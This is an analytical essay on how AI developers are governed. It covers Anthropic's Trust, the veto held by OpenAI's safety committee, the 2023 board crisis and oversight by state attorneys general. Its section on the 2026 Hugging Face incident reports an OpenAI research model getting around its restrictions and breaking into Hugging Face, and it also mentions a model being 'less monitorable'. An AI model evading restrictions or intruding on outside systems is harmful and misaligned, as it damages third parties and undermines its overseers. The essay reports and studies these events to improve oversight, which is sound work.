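### What the Trust has done so far

The trustees have broad formal rights to information. Morley and colleagues report that they may request anything reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, including the company's resources. Anthropic may refuse to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. It must also give the Trust advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. By 2026 the trustees also received regular safety briefings, could request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and had to approve the reviewers.

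Axon's ethics board had no right to request documents as strong as this one. But the right helps only trustees who know what to ask for, which is another reason for more than one of them to understand how AI systems fail. The exception for customer information could also matter in a dispute over a military or intelligence contract, where the customer may be the main concern.

The public sees much less of the Trust's work than the trustees see of the company's. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, and Anthropic plans to publish the report every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires it to report to stockholders. This is a useful start, but a short commentary at the end of the company's own report is an awkward place to disagree with the company.

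The most favourable episode is the limited release of Mythos, a model that Anthropic offered to selected organisations instead of to all its customers. The Trust reportedly had a part in that decision. Whether this counts as an override depends on what Anthropic would have done without the trustees, since endorsing a restriction that the executives already wanted would not test the trustees' power.

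In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, had committed it to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. Its position had not changed by October, when Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

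The Trust had a chance to influence this decision. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trustees. If the Trust chose Liddell, its appointees held three of the six occupied seats by the middle of that month, and the board could hardly have approved the change if all three had opposed it, unless the chief executive broke a tie. The trustees may have found the argument about rivals convincing. It is a serious argument that a body devoted to the mission could accept in good faith, but it also favours the more profitable course, and a company can repeat it for as long as it has competitors.

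The change also removed a standard the trustees could have used to judge the directors. Under the old policy, the trustees could check whether the board had kept a specific promise to stop. Now they have to decide for themselves how much risk is too much, then find directors who agree.

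## Giving the board a veto and the means to use it

Anthropic's trustees can stop a release only through the directors they elect. The OpenAI Foundation also appoints directors, but its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can block a single release without removing any directors. This kind of veto is far easier to use, provided its holders hear about a decision early enough and understand what they are approving.

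### Replacing directors or blocking one decision

Suppose the nonprofit that appoints a company's board concludes on Monday that a model due for release on Friday is unsafe. With a veto, the nonprofit could stop the release by writing to the chief executive. If it could only appoint and remove directors, it would have to remove enough of them to change the majority, find replacements willing to join in the middle of a dispute, and get the new board to overrule the chief executive by Thursday.

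Removing directors also does more damage. The nonprofit loses people who may be good at the rest of the job, and investors, lenders and staff will assume something has gone badly wrong. Few boards would remove directors to get three more weeks of testing, so a nonprofit that can only replace directors will probably let most doubtful releases pass.

A veto lets the committee block a model, but it doesn't let the committee make the company hire safety researchers or choose a more careful chief executive. Executives can resubmit a rejected model with small changes until the members tire of refusing. They may also come to treat safety as the committee's problem and submit models they would once have held back.

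The SSC's veto rests on a contract. If the Foundation had no other power, OpenAI Group could break the contract and pay damages, which is the weakness Schuett and colleagues found in external ethics boards. The Foundation can also remove the directors who allowed the breach. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would be disciplining a board they belong to.

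### The committee's members and powers

The SSC's members all serve part-time. In 2024 The Decoder named four: Kolter, its chair, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), so Christiano's arrival brought it to five if nobody had left.

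D'Angelo is the only SSC member among the six Foundation directors whose business ties Not For Private Gain listed. If the SSC decides by simple majority, Kolter and Christiano need one more vote from the other three members, compared with four more on the full board. These are good reasons for similar arrangements to give the veto to a committee with few conflicts instead of the whole board.

Under the restructuring agreements, the SSC oversees how OpenAI Group develops and deploys its models and can require safeguards, including halting a release. Not For Private Gain quotes a clause that lets it do so even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Executives therefore cannot overcome an objection by showing that they followed the Preparedness Framework, the OpenAI policy that sets those thresholds and determines when a model is safe to release. In an interview that Fortune carried,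 Kolter said the committee covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot that harms people's mental health.

OpenAI has not published the documents that define these powers in detail. The agreements tie these powers to the committee's practice before the restructuring, which the nonprofit's board apparently set out in a written consent dated September 15, 2024. Neither the consent nor the contract containing the veto was public when Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement two years later.

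The missing wording could determine who holds the veto. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that the SSC would oversee model launches "along with the full board" and have the authority to delay them. If the full board must agree to a delay, Kolter and Christiano lose the advantage of the smaller committee.

In September 2026, the current version of the Preparedness Framework still dated from April 2025 and did not reflect the SSC's power to require safeguards or stop a release. Employees who followed it step by step might not realise that a committee of the nonprofit could overrule the result.

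### Two formal delays

The main evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter added that the committee had many other times asked for information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

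Kolter, under oath, described more power than the ethics boards at Google or Axon ever had. But the public does not know which models the SSC delayed, why, for how long or at what cost. His account would fit a delay of three days or three months. Suppose a model would bring in $5.2 billion in its first year, or about $100 million a week. Waiting three days for a missing test would postpone roughly $43 million of revenue, most of which the company might earn later. Waiting three months would postpone $1.3 billion and give rivals time to sign up the customers.

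The lack of pushback is hard to interpret for the same reason. Executives may accept the committee's authority so fully that they do not argue, or the committee may never have asked for anything they minded. A chief executive who stood to lose $1.3 billion would normally at least ask the members to reconsider.

The requests for data may matter more than the formal delays. A part-time member can ask for a test that nobody has run without having to prove that the model is dangerous, and the release waits until somebody runs it. Executives who expect such requests also have a reason to run the tests earlier. However, members have to know which test is missing to ask for it.

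OpenAI could publish the length of each delay without revealing much. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some of its training for two weeks and "incurred great cost". Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders cannot yet judge the SSC's two delays that way.

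### When the SSC heard about the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 tested whether bad news reaches the SSC.

OpenAI had warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the earliest to late May, when an internal team saw a model getting around its restrictions. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The security team opened an incident on July 5, after a server failed, but the leaders in charge did not know how much the other team had seen. The tests resumed on July 7. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on July 20.

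OpenAI has been much less precise about the SSC. When it disclosed its involvement on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on its new security controls and their impact. It later promised to take the finished review to the committee. While that review was under way, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing it. None of these statements gives the date the SSC first heard of a problem, and OpenAI's August summary of its findings does not mention the committee.

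In a September 9 letter to Altman, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when OpenAI had informed the SSC, what part the committee had played in the investigation, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Not For Private Gain called for OpenAI to answer similar questions in its first annual report on the mission.

The date would show what went wrong. If the SSC first heard in late July, almost eight weeks after the earliest warning, it had no chance to use its powers, and OpenAI needs better reporting rules. If it heard in June and let the tests continue, the members either misjudged the danger or received too little information to see it. Late notice seems more likely, since even the leaders handling the July 5 incident lacked some of the information.

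A veto limited to releases would not have helped. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody would have asked the SSC to approve it. The SSC's authority over development still gave it grounds to intervene, but OpenAI's policies are less consistent about internal models. The Preparedness Framework covers models deployed inside the company. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, covers models deployed externally, but internal ones only "in some cases".

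OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when employees must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No board committee can meet that quickly, so employees have to decide whether to stop, but restarting can usually wait a day or two. If the SSC had needed to approve the restart on July 7, somebody would at least have had to tell its members what had happened, and they could have asked whether other teams had seen anything similar.

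### A release on a 27-day schedule

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra and would slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It launched Astra, its most powerful model of the summer, 27 days later, on September 3. OpenAI presented the slowdown as a requirement of its Preparedness Framework, and it is unclear what part the SSC played.

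The SSC would have had no settled standard for judging the safeguards. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had planned to add requirements for critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, but had not added them when it classified Astra as critical. The launch also presented a safety committee with a clear choice, because OpenAI disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had deployed such a model only weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

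Suppose another developer also launches a model 27 days after the first warning. Its board has five part-time members, who can veto a public release but have no other rights.

| Day | Inside the company | What the committee knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Testers find signs that the model could help criminals break into computers; their manager calls the result preliminary | Nothing |
| 4 | Engineers start using the model to write the company's own software | Nothing, because this is not a release |
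| 11 | The sales team promises three large customers a launch date | Nothing |
| 18 | A business partner offers the model to some of its users abroad | Whatever the newspapers report |
| 24 | Executives send a 15-page summary of 400 pages of test results | The summary, with the first warning in a footnote |
| 26 | The committee meets for two hours | What the executives add |
| 27 | The company launches the model | The same as the public |

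The committee can still veto the launch on day 26. But even if its members asked for the full results on day 24, reading 400 pages at three minutes a page would take each of them 20 hours, and they have other jobs. The tester who found the problem is not at the meeting. If a member proposes a delay, the chief executive can truthfully answer that nobody on the committee has identified a fault in the model, that customers have a date and that a partner is already using it. The members will probably approve the launch on condition that the company keeps watching for misuse. Nobody will have broken a rule, and the committee's record will show that it reviewed the release.

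The partner's early launch has a precedent. Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to testimony summarised in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). The witness, former employee Rosie Campbell, did not think the model was very dangerous. She thought the company needed safety processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. When OpenAI's lawyers asked, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

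### What a veto needs

A veto should start with a list of decisions that the company may not take without the committee's approval. Each item should ideally depend on a plain fact, such as the start of a training run above a certain cost, the first use of a model inside the company, a partner's first access, a public launch, the removal of a safeguard, or a restart after a serious incident. Employees know whether a partner has access, even if they could argue for weeks about whether that access raises a safety issue. With such a list, the committee in the example would have heard about the model by day 4.

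The list must also exclude some updates. If a company ships 50 a year, a member who spends 20 hours reviewing each one needs 1,000 hours, about half of a full-time job. The company could skip the review for an update that scores no higher than the previous version on tests for dangerous capabilities and keeps the same safeguards. The committee's staff should check a sample of these exemptions, since executives would otherwise have a reason to describe every new model as an update.

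Deadlines should run from the day the committee has a complete file. Ten working days would be reasonable for a major release. The drafter also has to decide what happens if the committee does not answer. If silence counts as approval, executives can send several files at once and wait, but if it counts as refusal, an absent or disorganised committee can stop the business. A major release should need explicit approval, and a minor one could go ahead after the deadline. Any member could also have the right to hold a release for 72 hours to give the others time to meet.

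A halt can do harm too. A model that could help criminals break into computers could also help defenders find the same weaknesses, but defenders cannot use it during a halt. The committee should therefore give written reasons for each halt, and the halt should lapse after 60 days unless the committee renews it. Renewal would force the members to look at new evidence, although executives might be tempted to wait out the 60 days instead of fixing the problem. The committee can prevent that by stating at the start which test the model has to pass.

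Members also need the full logs of safety tests, including failed and abandoned ones, and any written disagreement among the testers. In 2024 OpenAI planned for company leaders to brief the SSC on safety evaluations, which lets those leaders choose what to emphasise. Not For Private Gain notes that the restructuring agreements already entitle the nonprofit to the access it needs to OpenAI Group's research, models and employees. That right gives the SSC a basis for requesting the records.

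Outside testers could supply some of this evidence if the company does not control what they see. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Blumenthal, The New York Times reported that OpenAI set the terms and gave them data from only one week. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a more ambitious arrangement, which began in November 2026, for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce to evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The SSC would gain most if it could choose some of their questions and receive their findings at the same time as management.

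The board then needs people to read this material. Lopatto and Field reported that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI at the time of Kolter's testimony, but those people worked for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group, though it had hired people to make grants. Management can also reorganise the teams that the committee relies on. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

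Ten specialists at $1 million a year each would give the SSC a capable staff for $10 million, or 1% of the Foundation's planned spending for the year from March 2026. The restructuring agreements require OpenAI Group to provide the nonprofit with people and resources free of charge, but an employee on loan from the company may hesitate to criticise managers they will later work for again. The Foundation would do better to hire these specialists itself, along with a lawyer for the committee.

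Even a well-staffed committee will miss things that employees know. In October 2026 the SSC received a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up and unsure which contacts with outside experts the company allowed. They denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within the norms of the time. The letter gives only their side, so it isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them. But Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, so the SSC had good reason to want to hear from him while he still worked there.

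Employees should be able to take a concern, with confidential documents, to the committee's own staff without telling a manager. The company should also have to notify the committee before it dismisses anyone who has done so in the past year, so that members can interview the employee and ask for the test results before the employee loses access to them. The committee should not have a right to block the dismissal, because that could protect someone who had seriously broken the rules.

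## Holding a decision when staff and funders resist: OpenAI in 2023

A board with a clear duty, secure seats and good information can still be forced to reverse a decision if the company's staff refuse to accept it. On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, but four days later they agreed to take him back, and most of them gave up their seats.

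### The five days

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, who held no stock in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On November 16, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The dismissal needed all four votes, because removing the chief executive took a simple majority of the board.

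The directors told Altman that they were firing him in a video call at noon on Friday, November 17. In the public announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The directors gave no examples. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the for-profit company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, learned of the decision only moments before the public did. Brockman, who had lost his position as chair, resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were also leaving, including the head of a team that evaluated AI risks.

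Over the weekend, Thrive Capital and other investors campaigned for Altman's return while OpenAI's executives negotiated with the directors. Fried and Reiter recount that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about an "evil coup". Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had reportedly finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff, according to The American Bazaar.

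On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. They also said in a statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati apparently refused to sign it. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted every director to resign and the board to reinstate both men. They called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for all OpenAI employees, according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. Murati signed first,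 and Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman.

Many employees also had money at stake. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, they had hoped to sell some of their shares to outside investors, who were now pulling out and considering whether to value the shares at zero. When Thrive bought employees' shares in February 2024, the price valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier price would have sold for about $2.8 million.

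The remaining directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the talks did not lead to a deal. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed the discussions in testimony.

On Tuesday, November 21, the directors agreed to rehire Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined it. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

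### Safety or candour

Whether the directors were making an ethical decision against profit depends on why they dismissed Altman. In December 2023 the new board's special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, they concluded that the directors dismissed Altman because of a loss of trust between them, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

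The new board had good reason to welcome that conclusion, and it published only the summary. But the former directors' testimony in 2026 is mostly consistent with the conclusion. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Toner described "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had come to doubt that they could trust what he told them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document in which he accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Murati, who supplied much of the material, called her own concerns "completely management related". Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

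Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. Toner testified that Altman had not given the directors complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, which it ran jointly with Microsoft to check risky models before release, and Altman told the directors that the model did not need one. Other complaints had little to do with safety. In a 2024 interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

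The directors therefore seem to have dismissed Altman mainly because they no longer trusted what he told them, and safety was one of the subjects on which they wanted to trust him. They were trying to keep their ability to override management, since directors who cannot trust the chief executive's account of a model cannot tell when to hold it back. The dismissal was not itself an override, because they did not order OpenAI to delay a model or turn down a contract. David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, argued that a board cannot accept a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe.

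Employees revolted against the sudden removal of a popular leader, which the board had barely explained. They might have reacted differently to a three-month delay backed by a published test result. But investors and Microsoft could have used the same pressure against either decision.

### Why legal power was not enough

The directors' legal position was strong throughout. Investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board and had accepted in writing that the mission came first. OpenAI had also advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors themselves decided to give in.

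The board legally controlled OpenAI, but the company could do little without its staff. If they had all resigned, OpenAI would have kept its existing models and its name, but it needed researchers to build the next model and engineers to keep the current ones running. Employees were free to leave, and California voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes Altman telling an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". Microsoft was the largest outside investor, the main supplier and the employer offering everyone a new job. It also had rights to some of OpenAI's technology. Asked at the trial what would have happened if OpenAI had collapsed, Nadella said, "It all just doesn't disappear", according to Courthouse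 News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Microsoft kept supporting OpenAI in public and did not have to threaten to switch off the servers. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting their own company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. His motive may have been defensive, but Microsoft's offer of jobs to all the employees made their threat to leave more believable, because they could move together.

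### When holding firm serves the mission

A board that expects its staff to walk out should hold firm only if losing them would serve the mission better than giving in. The director who thought OpenAI's destruction might be consistent with the mission was applying this rule. A board that believes its company is about to build something catastrophic may be right to let it collapse. But a walkout in November 2023 would have ended the nonprofit's control over the work without stopping it, because the same people could have continued it at Microsoft.

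Directors rarely know whether employees will carry out a threat to leave, so they also have to estimate how likely a walkout is. The table uses invented scores from 0 to 100 for how well the mission fares. In the first row, holding firm is worth 80 if the staff stay and 20 if they leave, while giving in is worth 50. At a 50% chance of a walkout, holding firm is also worth 50 on average, so the board should hold firm only if it thinks the chance is below 50%.

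| Invented situation | Board holds, staff stay | Board holds, staff leave | Board gives in | Hold if the chance of a walkout is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff would move together to one partner | 80 | 20 | 50 | Below 50% |
| Staff would scatter among many employers | 80 | 40 | 50 | Below 75% |
| The board could get good terms for giving in | 80 | 20 | 60 | Below 33% |
| Giving in would end all real oversight | 80 | 20 | 15 | Anything, even 100% |

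The 747 employees who signed, 97% of the staff, would not necessarily all have left. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and some wanted to prevent the move to Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. The directors could not tell which signatories were ready to leave, and losing even half the staff might have crippled the company.

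The directors also won concessions in return for giving in. D'Angelo stayed, although the employees had demanded that every director resign; Altman came back without a board seat; and the new board ordered an inquiry. These terms may not have protected the mission for long. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced, and that by the end of 2024 OpenAI was closing both teams that worked on long-term safety. Fried and Reiter go further, arguing that the directors defeated their own mission. A board in this position should also consider the effect on later disputes, because once employees and investors have reversed one decision, they have reason to expect they can reverse another.

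### The argument that profit wins in the end

Roberto Tallarita, who co-wrote the merger studies on constituency statutes, argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash. Fried and Reiter quote him and also cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who points out that venture investors supply money in stages and can demand a change of priorities before each one. Investors can therefore put pressure on a board without having voting rights. A developer that has $10 billion in cash and spends $2 billion a month can defy its funders for five months, and its directors know this when they vote.

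Sutskever's testimony supports the first part of this argument. When the judge asked whether OpenAI could have made its early technology powerful without substantial capital, he compared the difference to that between "an ant and a cat" and added that without funding "there is no big computer".

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds employees and suppliers to the argument. The phrase "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for companies with many small shareholders. In their account, a bidder offers a high price for the company and plans to recover the cost by dropping an expensive commitment, such as controlling pollution. Each shareholder knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution sell. Directors who want to keep control therefore drop the commitment themselves before any bidder appears.

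OpenAI had no such crowd of shareholders. The law review note argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and whom the company cannot do without. People whose shares could make them rich have reason to accept more risk than people on a fixed salary, who have good reason to want a stable employer. If those shareholders are also hard to replace, directors have to listen to them. OpenAI and Anthropic carefully limited shareholders' powers but gave shares to people with more practical power than any ordinary shareholder.

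This account of the incentives is convincing, but it only partly explains the revolt. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman despite holding a stake that was worth about $5 billion two years later. Campbell's stated reason for signing was unrelated to her shares. The note also acknowledges that its explanation of events is speculative, and that the board may simply have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react.

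Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion by May 2026, although the nonprofit still appointed the company's directors. This valuation is hard to interpret. Investors may have decided that they could tolerate nonprofit control, or they may have concluded from the board's defeat in 2023 that it would not obstruct them again.

### The argument that the board prepared badly

The rival explanation is that these directors made mistakes that a better board could have avoided. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Nadella thought somebody should have called him first and described the episode as "amateur city". He testified that he never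 got a clear explanation.

The choice of Murati as interim chief executive did the most damage. She had shared serious complaints about Altman and agreed to take over, but had not agreed to defend the decision. According to Toner, Murati did not want to stay in the role unless the directors could make the dismissal look legitimate, and did not see that her own support would make it so. Toner testified that Murati waited to see how the wind blew, without realising that "she was the wind", Field reported. Employees did not learn that weekend how much Murati and Sutskever had contributed to the case against Altman. They saw a board of near-strangers remove their leader and then replace his successor within two days.

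The directors had some reason for secrecy before the vote. They needed all four votes, and Altman could have used any warning to win over one of them or rally the staff. But they did not have to stay silent afterward. By Friday afternoon they had the 52-page document, and a fuller explanation in the announcement would have added no risk, except perhaps in a lawsuit. They could have described two or three incidents with dates, including the missing safety review, and given employees something to argue about besides loyalty to Altman.

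Better preparation might have divided the staff and given the board more time, but it would not have provided OpenAI with another source of computing or removed the employees' interest in the share sale. Bad preparation is probably why the board lost within five days, and the board had no way to recover because the company depended on its staff and Microsoft. The episode does not show whether a well-prepared board would also have lost, because this one was both badly prepared and under strong financial pressure.

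### What a board can arrange beforehand

A board should always have a successor who could take over the same day. That person needs to know the reasons for a dismissal, accept them and promise to explain them to the staff. If no senior executive will do so, the directors should find that out before they vote. A director who plans to rely on employees' private complaints should also ask the employees whether they would repeat them to colleagues, and should not count anyone who refuses as a supporter.

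The directors could also begin with a step they can reverse, such as putting the chief executive on paid leave for 30 days while outside lawyers investigate. They could then publish the main findings with their decision. This would have met WilmerHale's objections that there was no inquiry or hearing. But it would give a popular chief executive a month to organise resistance, so the board would need to give the successor full authority from the first day and tell staff when to expect a decision.

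How a company pays its staff matters long before a crisis. OpenAI's board acted while employees were waiting to sell shares, so dismissing the chief executive threatened money they may already have been planning to spend. Regular sales on a fixed timetable, with buyers who cannot withdraw because the chief executive changes, would reduce that fear, although buyers would want a lower price in return. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets, but notes that somebody has to measure safety and that a three-year award will not reflect a danger that appears in ten years. It also discusses bonds that the company need not repay if it keeps to its social goals. These could raise cash for salaries but, the paper argues, would probably not attract enough buyers.

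A developer is safer with several suppliers of computing than with one. If its largest supplier provides 40% of its computing and leaves, the developer can still run 60% of its work. Having several suppliers helps less if they are all shareholders who want the same release, or if the developer has promised each of them large payments whatever happens. A cash reserve helps more directly, since each additional month of spending it covers gives the board another month before it needs outside money.

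Investors can also agree in advance to terms that go beyond a warning that they may lose their money. A supply contract could require a partner to keep providing computing at the same price for 12 months after any change of leadership. It could also bar the partner from hiring more than a few of the developer's staff during that time, if competition law allows it. A hiring limit would not have stopped Altman from founding a company or joining another rival, but it would have removed the offer that let 747 people threaten to leave together. A developer has the best chance of getting such terms before it depends on the partner. By November 2023, four years after Microsoft's first investment, OpenAI could not easily have replaced Microsoft.

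## Making the board answer to regulators and courts

OpenAI's directors gave in to staff and investors in 2023, but a board can also fail its mission when nobody is pressuring it. Its members might approve every release without reading the test results, or give investors control of the company on favorable terms. Someone outside the board then needs the right to take the directors to court. For a charity, that is usually a state attorney general. Anthropic's Trust depends on the company and its stockholders for enforcement.

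### Who can sue over a charitable mission

A charity has no stockholders who can sue directors for losing them money, and the people it serves are often too scattered to organise. Delaware law therefore has the attorney general represent a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to Delaware News. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets under a statute that also covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco, so it answers to both states' attorneys general.

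Members of the public usually cannot sue a charity to make it do its job, because courts require a plaintiff to have a particular stake in the dispute. This rule keeps charities from having to spend their money on endless lawsuits. Letting everyone who might benefit from AGI sue the Foundation would expose it to suits from about eight billion people, including OpenAI's competitors.

Most donors are in the same position, because a completed gift belongs to the charity. A donor can avoid this by setting terms before giving. For example, someone giving $50 million to a new AI nonprofit could make the gift conditional on the nonprofit keeping control of its company, and reserve the right to sue or redirect the money if it does not.

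Insiders can sometimes sue when outsiders cannot. California lets directors and officers of its own charities sue over a breach of charitable trust, and its attorney general can also authorise a private person to sue. It is less clear whether Kolter or Christiano could sue the other directors of a Delaware nonprofit. A drafter should give nonprofit-only directors an express right to do so and a budget for lawyers.

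A court that finds a breach can block a transaction, remove directors, make them repay what the charity lost or put someone else in charge of its assets. But judges give nonprofit directors much of the latitude they give company directors. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would need evidence of those reasons. Directors who had read the test results and recorded an honest belief that the release would benefit humanity would probably win.

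### How two attorneys general changed OpenAI's plan

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a public benefit corporation. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had apparently started earlier, since his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) refers to a year-and-a-half investigation. OpenAI's December 2024 plan to end nonprofit control would have ended nearly all of the two offices' oversight of the business, because they regulate charities.

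Both officials had bargaining power without suing. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company became a more conventional business. A two-year court case could therefore have hurt OpenAI even if it eventually won. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, and the two offices negotiated with it for almost six more months.

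OpenAI did not concede that the law required this. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". It also reserved its arguments about the extent of his authority, including one about the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal management. If a court had accepted that argument, California might have had little say over the directors of a Delaware nonprofit.

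The attorneys general recovered a good deal for the charity. In January 2025 the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth $30 billion, between 9% and 19% of the company. It ended up with 26%, worth $130 billion. But the agreements did not restore the caps on investors' profits or the nonprofit's earlier right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, which used to exclude AGI, now include it.

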